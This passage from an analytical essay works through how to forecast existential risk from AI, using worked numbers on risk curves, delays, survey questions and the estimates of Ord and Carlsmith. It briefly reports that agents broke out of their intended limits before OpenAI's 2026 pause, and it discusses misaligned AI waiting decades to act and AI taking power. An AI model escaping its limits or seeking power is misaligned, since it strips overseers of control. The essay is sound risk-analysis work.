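These calculations cover existential catastrophe from any cause. If an asteroid destroys humanity in 2032, before AGI arrives, that future counts as safe in the forecast for AI-caused catastrophe. In McAleese's model, delaying AGI therefore always lowers AI risk until that risk reaches zero, even in years when delay raises total existential risk. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would count as AI-caused, so a forecaster has to decide how much of the 8.4% involves AI before separating AI risk from total risk.

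### Safety work after AGI becomes possible

McAleese's curve and Bostrom's basic one both assume that safety improves steadily over time. Bostrom also describes a version in which progress depends on whether researchers have the AGI system itself to study. Before AGI exists, they can work only on its predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once developers have an AGI they could deploy, progress is very rapid for several weeks or months, because researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their work. Progress stays fast for about another year, then returns to its earlier pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow.

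Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year before AGI. After five years the risk is 20% × 0.95⁵, or 15.5%. In the first three months after AGI becomes possible, researchers remove 30% of what is left, lowering the risk to 10.8%. Over the following year they remove 20% of the remainder, lowering it to 8.7%. Fifteen months of work with the real system therefore cut the risk by 6.8 points, compared with 4.5 points in the five years before.

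A forecaster who dates AGI by when it first becomes possible would also have to estimate how long developers will wait before they deploy it. For AGI that first becomes possible in five years, the risk is 15.5% if developers deploy it at once and 8.7% if they wait fifteen months. A forecaster who is unsure can average the two, which gives a conditional risk of 12.1% at even odds.

### Learning that AGI came late and making it come late

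Kokotajlo answered 50% for each of the last two periods in the 2022 poll and was surprised that his answers were so high. In a comment on LessWrong, he explained that he had often said people would probably be all right if Cotra and Christiano, whose timelines were longer, were right. If he held Cotra's timelines, his overall probability of doom would be below 50%. But the poll asked him to suppose that AGI arrived late, and he still thought early arrival was much more likely.

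When he imagined AGI arriving in 2042, he assigned some of the probability to futures in which Cotra had been roughly right and the rest to stranger ones. In his example, a frightening AI accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban, which lasts 15 years until North Korea builds AGI. By then AGI would be cheaper to build and takeoff would be faster, so he expected such futures to be more dangerous than the ones Cotra had in mind.

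Two invented forecasters can reproduce the effect. They disagree only about whether AGI is hard to build. Both think that if it is hard, it has a 50% chance of arriving in the 2040s, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it arrives then. If it is easy, both think it will arrive before 2035 unless a ban stops it, and they give a 12.5% chance that a ban delays it until the 2040s, with a 70% risk of catastrophe in that case.

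| | Forecaster who expects AGI soon | Forecaster who expects AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AGI is hard to build | 20% | 80% |
| Hard to build, arrives in the 2040s | 20% × 50% = 10% | 80% × 50% = 40% |
| Easy to build, arrives in the 2040s after a ban | 80% × 12.5% = 10% | 20% × 12.5% = 2.5% |
| Risk given arrival in the 2040s | (10 × 40% + 10 × 70%)/20 = 55% | (40 × 40% + 2.5 × 70%)/42.5 = 42% |

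The two forecasters agree on how dangerous each kind of future is, but their estimates of the risk if AGI arrives in the 2040s differ by 13 percentage points. The first thinks a ban would explain such a late arrival half the time, while the second thinks the reason would almost always be that AGI was hard to build. A risk curve therefore depends on the timeline forecast of the person who drew it, and combining it with someone else's dates gives only an approximation. Lifland's 2022 curve may not suit a forecaster with much shorter timelines today, even if she agrees with everything he said about the causes of risk.

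A risk curve is also a poor guide to how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy to build, arriving in 2030 with a 60% risk, or hard to build, arriving in 2040 with a 30% risk. If it proved easy to build but governments held it back until 2040, and each extra year of safety work lowered the risk by one percentage point, the risk would fall to 50%, not 30%. The other 20 points of the difference between the two cases come from the slower takeoff that goes with AGI being hard to build.

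Without the delay, the total risk is the average of 60% and 30%, or 45%. With the delay, it is the average of 50% and 30%, or 40%. Someone who read the old curve at 2040 would expect a total of 30%, and so would overstate the benefit threefold, as a reduction of 15 percentage points instead of 5.

A risk estimate needs the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives in each period, taking into account all the possible reasons for it arriving then. These include bans, wars and technical obstacles, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 45% if governments don't delay AGI and 40% if they do. If she gives the delay a 30% chance, her total is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 40%, or 43.5%. A government deciding whether to impose the delay needs to compare 45% with 40% instead.

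The poll answers are also poor evidence of what a delay would achieve. The median risk estimate falls by about 1.2 points a year between the midpoints of 2025–2030 and 2040–2060, which is close to McAleese's guess for the effect of safety research. But respondents were estimating the risk if AGI turned out to be late, and part of the decline may reflect the slower takeoff they associated with late arrival.

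### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. In its September post *Path to Astra*, it said it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

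A short pause has little direct effect on when AGI arrives. If the two-week pause in August had delayed AGI by two weeks everywhere, the risk would have fallen by about 0.04 points, at McAleese's rate of one point a year. The actual delay was probably shorter, because other companies kept working. The benefit could be larger if current systems are close enough to AGI for researchers to learn from them what they would learn from AGI itself, as in Bostrom's version with rapid late progress. The benefit also depends on whether the company uses the time for safety work.

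A pause is also evidence about how dangerous the systems are. OpenAI paused after its own agents had broken out of their intended limits. Bostrom's model of safety testing shows how much such a warning could change a risk estimate. A system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, which averages 50%, and the system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. Without any safety work between tests, one failure raises the average risk to about 80%, and one pass lowers it to about 20%. Real incidents are much less clear-cut than these tests, and developers can fix some of the faults they reveal. But a forecaster can reasonably raise their estimate of the danger when a company pauses because something went wrong, even if pausing was the safest thing to do.

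The same news may show that companies are willing to stop when they see a warning, which would lower the estimate. A forecaster has to consider both effects on the risk in each period, as well as any change in the dates. In the illustrative forecast with a total risk of 12.25%, AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in 2027–2029, with a 20% conditional risk, and a 30% chance of arriving in 2030–2034, with a 15% conditional risk. Suppose the pauses and the calls for pacing lead her to move five percentage points of probability from the first period to the second. If she leaves the risk curve unchanged, her total falls by 5% × (20% − 15%), or 0.25 points, to 12%.

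If she also concludes from the incidents behind the pauses that AGI would be two percentage points more dangerous in both periods, the first period contributes 20% × 22% = 4.4 points and the second 35% × 17% = 5.95 points. With the 2.75 points from later periods, her total is 13.1%, so her risk estimate has gone up even though her timelines have become longer.

She would need to treat calls for coordinated pacing separately, because they may not lead to any delay. She would first have to estimate how likely an agreement is and how long it would last, then consider who would keep working in the meantime. Bostrom warns that a pause could shift development towards less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. OpenAI has promised to resume once it has better safeguards, so the length of its pause is also informative. A quick restart could mean that the problem was easy to fix or that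 OpenAI gave in to commercial pressure, while a long pause could mean that the safeguards keep failing.

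## Should risk be concentrated in the years when arrival is expected?

In the illustrative forecast, AI has a 12.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. That total doesn't show how much of the risk falls in 2031 or in 2081. A government planning its next five years needs an estimate for those years, which depends heavily on how it divides the total across the century.

### Three ways to spread a century's risk

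The simplest way to spread the risk is to give every year the same amount. There are 73 years from 2027 to 2099, so each gets 12.25/73, or about 0.17 percentage points.

Another way is to assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that every year carries the same probability h of catastrophe if none has happened before. Humanity then gets through all 73 years with probability (1 − h)⁷³, which must equal 87.75%. So

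h = 1 − 0.8775^(1/73) = 0.179%.

By the end of 2034, eight years in, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00179)⁸, or 1.4%.

The third way follows the arrival distribution. It assigns each period its arrival probability multiplied by its conditional risk. These are the same products that were added to get 12.25%.

| Period | Even spread | Constant hazard rate | Shaped by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 0.50 points | 0.54 points | 5.00 points |
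| 2030–2034 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 4.50 |
| 2035–2049 | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.00 |
| 2050–2099 | 8.39 | 8.22 | 0.75 |
| All years before 2035 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 9.50 |

Each column adds up to 12.25 points, apart from rounding, so three people who held these views would agree on the total risk for the century. But the third would expect nearly seven times as much risk before 2035 as the second.

A constant hazard rate suits dangers such as asteroids, but it fits AI poorly if the danger begins when someone builds AGI. In the third column, the average hazard rate falls a hundredfold, from 1.7% a year in 2027–2029 to 0.017% a year in 2050–2099.

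Someone who has an estimate of total risk and an arrival distribution, but no risk curve, can divide the total in proportion to the arrival probabilities. The years before 2035 hold 55 of the 90 percentage points of arrival probability before 2100, so they would get 12.25 × 55/90, or 7.5 points of risk. The table gives them two points more because early arrivals have a higher conditional risk.

Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates and converted several of them to annual probabilities. Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe from all causes by 2120. Aird entered this as 17% over 100 years and converted it to 1 − 0.83^(1/100), or 0.19% a year. The astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that civilisation would not survive the century became 0.71% a year, and the philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries became 0.07% a year.

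The conversion makes Leslie's five-century estimate comparable with Ord's one-century estimate, but it doesn't show how much risk either of them expected in a particular year. Using 0.19% as Ord's risk for 2030 means assuming that the risk is the same every year, although Ord attributes more than half of the total to AI.

### The argument for concentrating the risk

The argument for the third column has three premises:

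1. AI can't cause an existential catastrophe until it has some particular capability.
2. Forecasters can say roughly when it will have that capability.
3. If a catastrophe follows, it follows soon.

If all three hold, most of the risk belongs in the years when the capability is likely to arrive. *AI Risk timelines* (2026) presents a nearly extreme version of this reasoning. It argues that the deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which it puts in 2026. It predicts that AGI will rapidly improve itself into superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. With a conditional risk near 100% and almost no delay, the arrival distribution is also the distribution of catastrophe dates, so a 10% chance of AGI in some year means nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe. With the 20% conditional risk that the illustrative forecast gives to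 the earliest arrivals, the same chance of AGI would add only two percentage points of risk.

Misuse is the main challenge to the first premise, since people can do great harm with AI that falls well short of AGI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce risk over the next five years. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. But "catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, so the survey doesn't show that existential risk is already high.

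The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides a more direct test. It reports expert forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by then. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the chance is 1%, about twelve times higher. The experts seem to think that weaker AI could kill on this scale, but that most of the danger depends on stronger systems. Their forecasts are much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event does happen in that period, the median expert gives even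 odds that it comes by 2035.

The first premise is also too simple if different dangers need different capabilities. AI may be able to help terrorists engineer a pandemic several years before it can do most human jobs, and may become able to overpower governments only after that. A forecaster who takes these dangers seriously needs an arrival distribution and a risk curve for each one, and her total risk may have several peaks. Putting all the risk at the date of AGI would place the pandemic risk too late and the takeover risk too early.

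As for the second premise, the risk can be only as concentrated as the arrival forecast. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2099, and equally dangerous whenever it came, the third column would be identical to the first. The forecasts may also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions made in 2022 by experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. A forecaster who makes this kind of error puts the peak of the risk in the wrong years, even if they are right about how dangerous AGI is.

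### When catastrophe comes long after arrival

The third premise matters most for the next few years. A misaligned system might wait decades before it acted, or people might hand over power so gradually that nobody could stop the process by the time it became dangerous. To allow for this, let R(t) be the probability that AGI arriving at time t ever causes an existential catastrophe. Let G(s) be the fraction of those catastrophes that happen within s years of arrival. Then

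Risk by time T = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) R(t) G(T − t) dt,

where f(t) is the arrival density. AGI that arrives at time t has T − t years left in which to cause a catastrophe before T. If catastrophe always comes at once, G is 1 and the formula reduces to the one without a delay.

The next table applies several delays to the illustrative forecast. It assumes that the conditional risks are eventual risks and that arrivals are spread evenly within each period.

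| Time from arrival to catastrophe | Risk before 2035 | Risk before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 12.25% |
| Always 5 years | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| Always 10 years | 0% | 12.1% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 500 years, all equally likely | 0.09% | 1.6% |

A ten-year delay moves all the near-term risk past 2035 but barely reduces the century's total. The risk remains as concentrated as before, with 9.5 points now falling in 2037–2044. A long delay therefore leaves risk as concentrated as a short one does, provided its length is predictable.

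An unpredictable delay spreads the risk over more years. In the last row, the average catastrophe comes 250 years after arrival. AGI that arrives in 2027–2029 has on average 71.5 years left in the century, so only 14% (71.5/500) of its catastrophes happen before the century ends, and it contributes 0.7 points instead of 5. The eventual risk is still 12.25%, but the risk this century is 1.6%, and someone who saw only that figure might think the forecaster considered AGI almost safe.

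### What forecasters expect

Surveys that ask for the risk by several dates show how people spread that risk over time. One was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed the questions in teams and wrote out their reasons. The table shows the median forecasts on AI, as reported by Hadshar, beside those of the institute's 2026 panel, which considered only the lesser catastrophe.

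| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same: experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
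| The same: experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022 the superforecasters put more than 90% of the century's extinction risk after 2050. Their median rises by about 0.0015 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by 0.007 points a year afterwards. The experts' median rises faster before 2050, at 0.054 points a year, than after it, at 0.038. These rates are rough, because the person with the median answer for 2050 may not be the one with the median answer for 2100.

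The superforecasters may have expected little early risk because they expected AGI to come late. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much. The risk they forecast could therefore have been highly concentrated around arrival dates that few people would now predict.

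A follow-up survey separated the delay after arrival from the arrival date by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters then put the risk of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts put it at 6% and 7%. Superforecasters therefore placed two thirds of the risk at least 30 years after arrival, compared with a seventh for experts. This evidence is weak because only 23 experts answered and the question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

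The rapid-progress answers from 2026 provide a similar test. Very capable AI exists by 2030 in that scenario, so uncertainty about arrival can't explain a late risk. Yet the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at only 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If the hazard rate were constant from mid-2026, a 10% chance by 2100 would imply 3.4% by the end of 2050. If catastrophe always came within a few years of arrival, the chance by 2050 would be nearly 10%. The experts' 5% is closer to the constant-rate figure. The delay before an existential catastrophe could be different, but these answers don't support the idea that the danger will mostly be over a few years after arrival.

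*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023, found the sharpest disagreement about delay. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median worried participant put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years.

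Arrival dates explain little of this gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require people.

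The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, though the two groups spread that risk over very different lengths of time. The totals are similar partly because the longer forecast covered more outcomes. It also counted misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10, so subtracting 0.12% from 30% does not give the sceptics' estimate of existential risk after 2100.

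### The time of perils

The thousand-year forecasts raise the question of what happens to the risk if humanity survives the arrival of AGI. Many people who worry about existential risk believe that new technology has brought about a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will give way to lasting safety if humanity survives it. Putting most of AI's risk near its arrival assumes something similar on a smaller scale.

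The choice has enormous consequences for the long run. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a model in which every century has the same risk r and, if humanity survives, the same value. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, so at a risk of 20% it is worth only four. If the 20% lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the future is worth

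0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8² × (0.999/0.001) = 641 centuries.

The next century is equally dangerous in both cases. Thorstad uses the contrast to argue that people who think the present risk is high can justify giving overwhelming priority to reducing it only if they also expect it to fall steeply. He doubts that it will, because future technology will probably be more destructive than today's. Hopes that humanity will become wiser lack detail, and settling other planets would mainly protect people from natural disasters, a small part of the danger. He also considers an economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most people who fear catastrophe blame new technology.

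Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the perils. The research organisation Rethink Priorities examined this possibility and listed 18 premises it may need, including that aligned AI could permanently solve every other existential risk. The organisation thought a low credence in the premises as a whole was reasonable, but it did not assign probabilities to them individually.

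Concentrating AI's risk within this century requires much less than that. AGI must either cause a catastrophe within a few decades or become fairly safe, but pandemics could remain as dangerous as ever. Thorstad's point about future technology also applies to AI, because each new generation might bring a new danger. Suppose that in the illustrative forecast, AGI that arrives before 2035 without causing a catastrophe carries a further risk of 0.1% a year from 2035 to 2099. AGI arrives this way in 45.5% of futures, and in those futures the chance of a catastrophe over the 65 years is 1 − 0.999⁶⁵, or 6.3%. This adds 2.9 percentage points to the century's risk, slightly more than the 2.75 points from all later arrivals.

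### How an earlier catastrophe reduces later risk

Humanity can go extinct only once, so a chance of extinction in one year reduces the chance that a later catastrophe causes it. Statisticians call such events competing risks.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone uses AI to engineer a pandemic that destroys humanity before AGI arrives. The illustrative forecast applies only to the other 98% of futures, so it adds 98% × 12.25%, or 12.0 points, for a total AI risk of 14.0%. Adding 2 and 12.25 would give 14.25%, which is too high because it counts deaths from AGI in futures where the pandemic has already destroyed humanity.

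Competing risks also move AI's share of the danger earlier. If S(t) is the probability that nothing else has destroyed humanity by time t, and catastrophe follows arrival at once, AI's contribution is

∫₀ᵀ f(t) R(t) S(t) dt.

Suppose other causes carry a risk of 1% a year from 2027, which is far higher than most estimates. AGI arrivals in 2027–2029 then contribute 4.93 points instead of 5, but arrivals in 2050–2099 contribute only 0.47 instead of 0.75. AI's total falls to 11.4%. At a more usual 0.09% a year, it falls by only about 0.1 points. (With a delay, humanity also has to survive other dangers until the AI catastrophe happens, so S would have to cover that time as well.)

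A forecaster should multiply by S(t) only if the arrival probabilities leave out the other dangers. Samotsvety's forecast, for example, assumed no earlier catastrophe. If "later or never" already includes futures in which a pandemic kills everyone first, multiplying by S(t) would remove those futures twice.

The four contributions in the illustrative forecast already cover different futures, so they need no such correction among themselves. Treating them as four independent dangers would give 1 − 0.95 × 0.955 × 0.98 × 0.9925, or 11.8%, which is about half a percentage point too low.

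Catastrophes that leave survivors are harder to separate, because one doesn't rule out another. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert who assumed rapid progress gave a 15% chance by 2100 that some cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and a 10% chance that AI would. The other causes could still have a combined chance above 5%, because both kinds of catastrophe could happen in the same future. If the other causes were independent of AI, their chance would be about 5.6%, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 15%. A nuclear war on that scale might also delay AGI by decades, which would change the arrival distribution.

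### Weighting by arrival a second time

The arrival distribution already moves risk towards the years when AGI is expected. In the illustrative forecast, arrival before 2035 gets 55% of the weight because the forecaster thinks it 55% likely. She may still feel that her estimate should reflect her short timelines, and multiply each period's weight by its arrival probability again. She then divides the new weights by their sum so that they add up to 100%.

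| AGI arrives in | Arrival probability | Squared | New weight | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 25% | 0.0625 | 27.8% | 20% | 5.6 points |
| 2030–2034 | 30% | 0.0900 | 40.0% | 15% | 6.0 |
| 2035–2049 | 20% | 0.0400 | 17.8% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 2050–2099 | 15% | 0.0225 | 10.0% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Later or never | 10% | 0.0100 | 4.4% | outside the horizon | 0 |
| Sum | 100% | 0.2250 | 100% | | 13.8% |

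Her risk estimate has risen from 12.25% to 13.8%, although she has learned nothing new. The new weights imply a 68% chance of AGI before 2035 and cut "later or never" from 10% to 4.4%.

The result also depends on where she draws the lines between periods. Suppose she had combined the first two into a single row for 2027–2034, with an arrival probability of 55% and a conditional risk of 9.5/55, or 17.3%. Her beliefs are the same, and the ordinary calculation still gives 55% × 17.3%, or 9.5 points, from those years and 12.25% overall. But the square of 0.55 is 0.3025, about twice the 0.1525 that the two separate squares add up to. The squares in the new table sum to 0.375, the combined row gets 80.7% of the weight, and the total risk becomes

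(0.3025 × 17.3% + 0.04 × 10% + 0.0225 × 5%) / 0.375 = 15.3%.

Using smaller periods can instead lower the estimated risk. If she divides the years before 2100 into months, spreads each period's probability evenly across its months and keeps "later or never" as one row, the squared monthly probabilities are so small that the last row gets nearly three quarters of the weight. The total risk then falls to 4.4%.

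This method can't be measuring a probability, because it turns the same beliefs into 4.4%, 13.8% or 15.3% depending on how someone divides the table. If the forecaster thinks 9.5 points is too little risk for the years before 2035, she has to change one of the beliefs behind it. She might decide that AGI is more likely to arrive by then, or that early arrival is more dangerous than she had thought, but she would need separate evidence for either change.

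## How timeline uncertainty gets counted twice

Few forecasters deliberately multiply by the probability of AGI twice, but it is easier to do so by accident with someone else's figure. An estimate of total risk already includes that probability, so multiplying the estimate by the probability of AGI counts it again. To avoid this, a reader has to know whether the estimate is of total risk or of risk conditional on AGI arriving.

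### Four kinds of risk estimate

The illustrative forecast gives four figures that someone might quote as "the risk from AI". The undated figure counts the whole "later or never" row as arrival after 2100, with a conditional risk of 5%.

| Kind of estimate | Example | Is the chance of arrival already inside? | What to multiply it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by a date | 12.25% by 2100 | Yes | Nothing |
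| Risk ever | 12.75% | Yes | Nothing, or the share of the danger that falls before a chosen date |
| Risk given AGI by a date | 13.6% given AGI by 2100 | Only the relative odds of the dates before 2100 | The probability of AGI by 2100 |
| Risk given AGI in a stated period | 20% given AGI in 2027–2029 | No | The probability of arrival in that period |

An estimate of the risk from AI by a given date already accounts for the chance that the AI doesn't arrive by then. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. A reader who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in that decade should not cut his figure to 5%, because that would count the uncertainty about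 arrival twice. If Hinton also put the chance of arrival at 50%, and only superintelligence could kill everyone, his estimate would imply a 20% risk if superintelligence arrives in that decade.

An undated risk is harder to use for planning. To get the risk by 2100, the forecaster multiplies 12.75% by 96%, the share of the risk that falls before then, which gives 12.25%. If she multiplied by the 90% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 instead, she would get 11.5%, which is too low because later arrivals are safer than average. The error grows for nearer dates. AGI has a 55% chance of arriving before 2035, and 55% of 12.75% is 7.0%, but the risk from those arrivals is 9.5%. Multiplying by the chance of arrival gives the right answer only if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, is equally dangerous whenever it comes, and causes any catastrophe at once.

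The 13.6% risk given AGI still depends on timelines, because it is an average over all arrival dates before 2100. Multiplying it by the 55% chance of AGI before 2035 gives 7.5% instead of the correct 9.5%, because the average includes later arrivals, which are safer.

Some estimates of this kind contain two dates. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (TD_Pilditch, 2022) presents a model of how people might lose control of AGI. If AGI exists by 2070, the model gives a 5.3% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and 11.2% by 2100. To get the total risk by 2100, a reader must multiply the 11.2% by the probability of AGI by 2070, the date the estimate assumes, and then add the risk from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100. If the probability of AGI by 2070 is 80%, the first part is 9.0 percentage points. The second part needs a separate estimate because the model's figures don't cover those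 later arrivals.

### What the AI Impacts surveys measure

News reports often give a survey's result without its question. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about extinction in several ways, which produce different kinds of answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording and results of the 2023 survey. The milestone in these surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

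| What the researchers asked in 2023 | Kind of estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Risk ever | 5% | 16.2% |
| Probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | Risk ever | 10% | 19.4% |
| The "future AI advances" question, with "within the next 100 years" added | Risk by a date | 5% | 14.4% |
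| Probability that the long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad, such as human extinction, assuming that HLMI "will at some point exist" | Risk given AGI, with no deadline | 5% | 9% |

Only the last of these should be multiplied by an arrival probability, which should be the probability that HLMI ever exists. The others already include that probability, although this is less clear for the question about control, because a respondent could assume that "future advanced AI systems" will exist.

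The average answers are too inconsistent for precise calculations. If only HLMI could cause extinction or disempowerment, the total risk could not exceed the risk given HLMI, yet the mean answers are 16.2% for the total and 9% given HLMI. Dividing the total by the conditional risk to recover the respondents' probability of HLMI would give 180%. Some respondents may have had weaker AI in mind, or may not have considered every form of disempowerment "extremely bad". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that small changes in wording produced large changes in other answers.

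The 1.8-point gap between the dated mean (14.4%) and the undated mean (16.2%) could be chance, because different people answered the two questions and the gap is less than two standard errors. Taken at face value, the means imply that 14.4/16.2, or 89%, of the danger falls within 100 years.

The Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the results of the newest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The undated question about AI advances now has a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The researchers' 50% date for HLMI has moved from 2047 to 2042. Multiplying the 10% by 50% to report a 5% risk by 2042 would repeat the shortcut that turned 9.5% into 7.0% above. It would also ignore that the respondent who gave the median risk may expect quite different dates from the one who gave the median timeline.

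Adding one word to a survey question can change what it measures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that reused the undated question but added the word "unimpeded". The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The organisers list several likely reasons for the high figure, including the new word and the fact that people chose to attend. If the audience took the word literally, they estimated the risk assuming nobody holds AI back. A forecaster who accepts their estimate, gives that assumption a 60% chance of holding, and puts the risk at 20% otherwise gets a total risk of 0.6 × 50.5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38.3%.

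### Ord's one in ten

Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) has probably suffered from this confusion more than any other, because it is well known and he described how he reached it. He put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 10. "Very roughly", he wrote, he started from the expert community's view that there was "something like a one in two chance" of AI agents that could outperform humans in almost every task within the century. Both figures cover the same hundred years, so dividing one by the other gives the risk if such agents arrive:

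10% / 50% = 20%.

Ord gives the 50% himself. The 20% is an inference from it that assumes no weaker AI could cause the catastrophe. Ord said that each of his risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so even with the 50% fixed, the conditional risk could be anywhere from about 7% to 60%.

It is also unclear which outcomes Ord's 1 in 10 covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord concentrates on AI that seizes control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow drift of power to machines as "other threats". If the 1 in 10 leaves these out, so does the 20%, and a forecaster who worries about misuse needs to add a separate estimate.

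Suppose a reader takes the 10% as the risk from AGI and multiplies it by Ord's one in two. She gets 5%. In full, she has calculated

50% × 50% × 20% = 5%,

which is the estimate Ord would have reached if he had thought AGI only 25% likely this century.

Comparing estimates of different kinds can also mislead, even if nobody multiplies anything. McAleese lists Ord's 10% beside an 18% from a 2014 expert survey, as answers to how likely superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe. The 18% is the experts' average given that human-level machine intelligence exists, so the comparable figure for Ord is 20%. On the list Ord looks much less worried than the experts, but once both figures are conditional he is about as worried as they were. (The 2014 survey also set a lower bar for the milestone, which was a machine able to do most jobs as well as a typical person.)

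Many people now think AGI this century is much more likely than one in two. A reader who gives it 90% can update Ord's estimate by taking out his arrival probability and putting in her own:

New total = old total × new arrival probability / old arrival probability = 10% × 90/50 = 18%.

This works only if the conditional risk stays at 20%, and there are good reasons to think it would not. The 20% is an average over the dates Ord considered possible. A reader who raises the chance of AGI to 90% has usually moved the dates earlier too, and if AGI is riskier the sooner it arrives, earlier dates raise the average.

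As McAleese notes, Ord's 10% figure also allows for the serious effort that humanity is likely to make to reduce AI risk, and the figure would probably be far higher without it. If AGI arrives within a few years, much of that work will not have happened.

Suppose 60 of the reader's 90 percentage points fall in years late enough for the effort to have had its full effect, when the conditional risk is 20%. The other 30 fall in earlier years, when it is 40%. Her total risk is then 60% × 20% + 30% × 40%, or 24%. But she might have become more optimistic since 2020, perhaps because language models have proved easier to train towards human values than older kinds of AI. If she now puts the conditional risk at 12% in all years, her total is 10.8%, close to Ord's starting figure, even though she thinks AGI almost twice as likely as he did.

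The allowance for efforts to reduce the risk can also be counted twice. Someone who halves Ord's 10% on the grounds that people will surely react to the danger repeats an adjustment Ord had already made.

### Carlsmith's chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) built his estimate as a chain of six premises, starting with the timeline. He considers "APS systems", which make plans, understand strategy and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Every premise is about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

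| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
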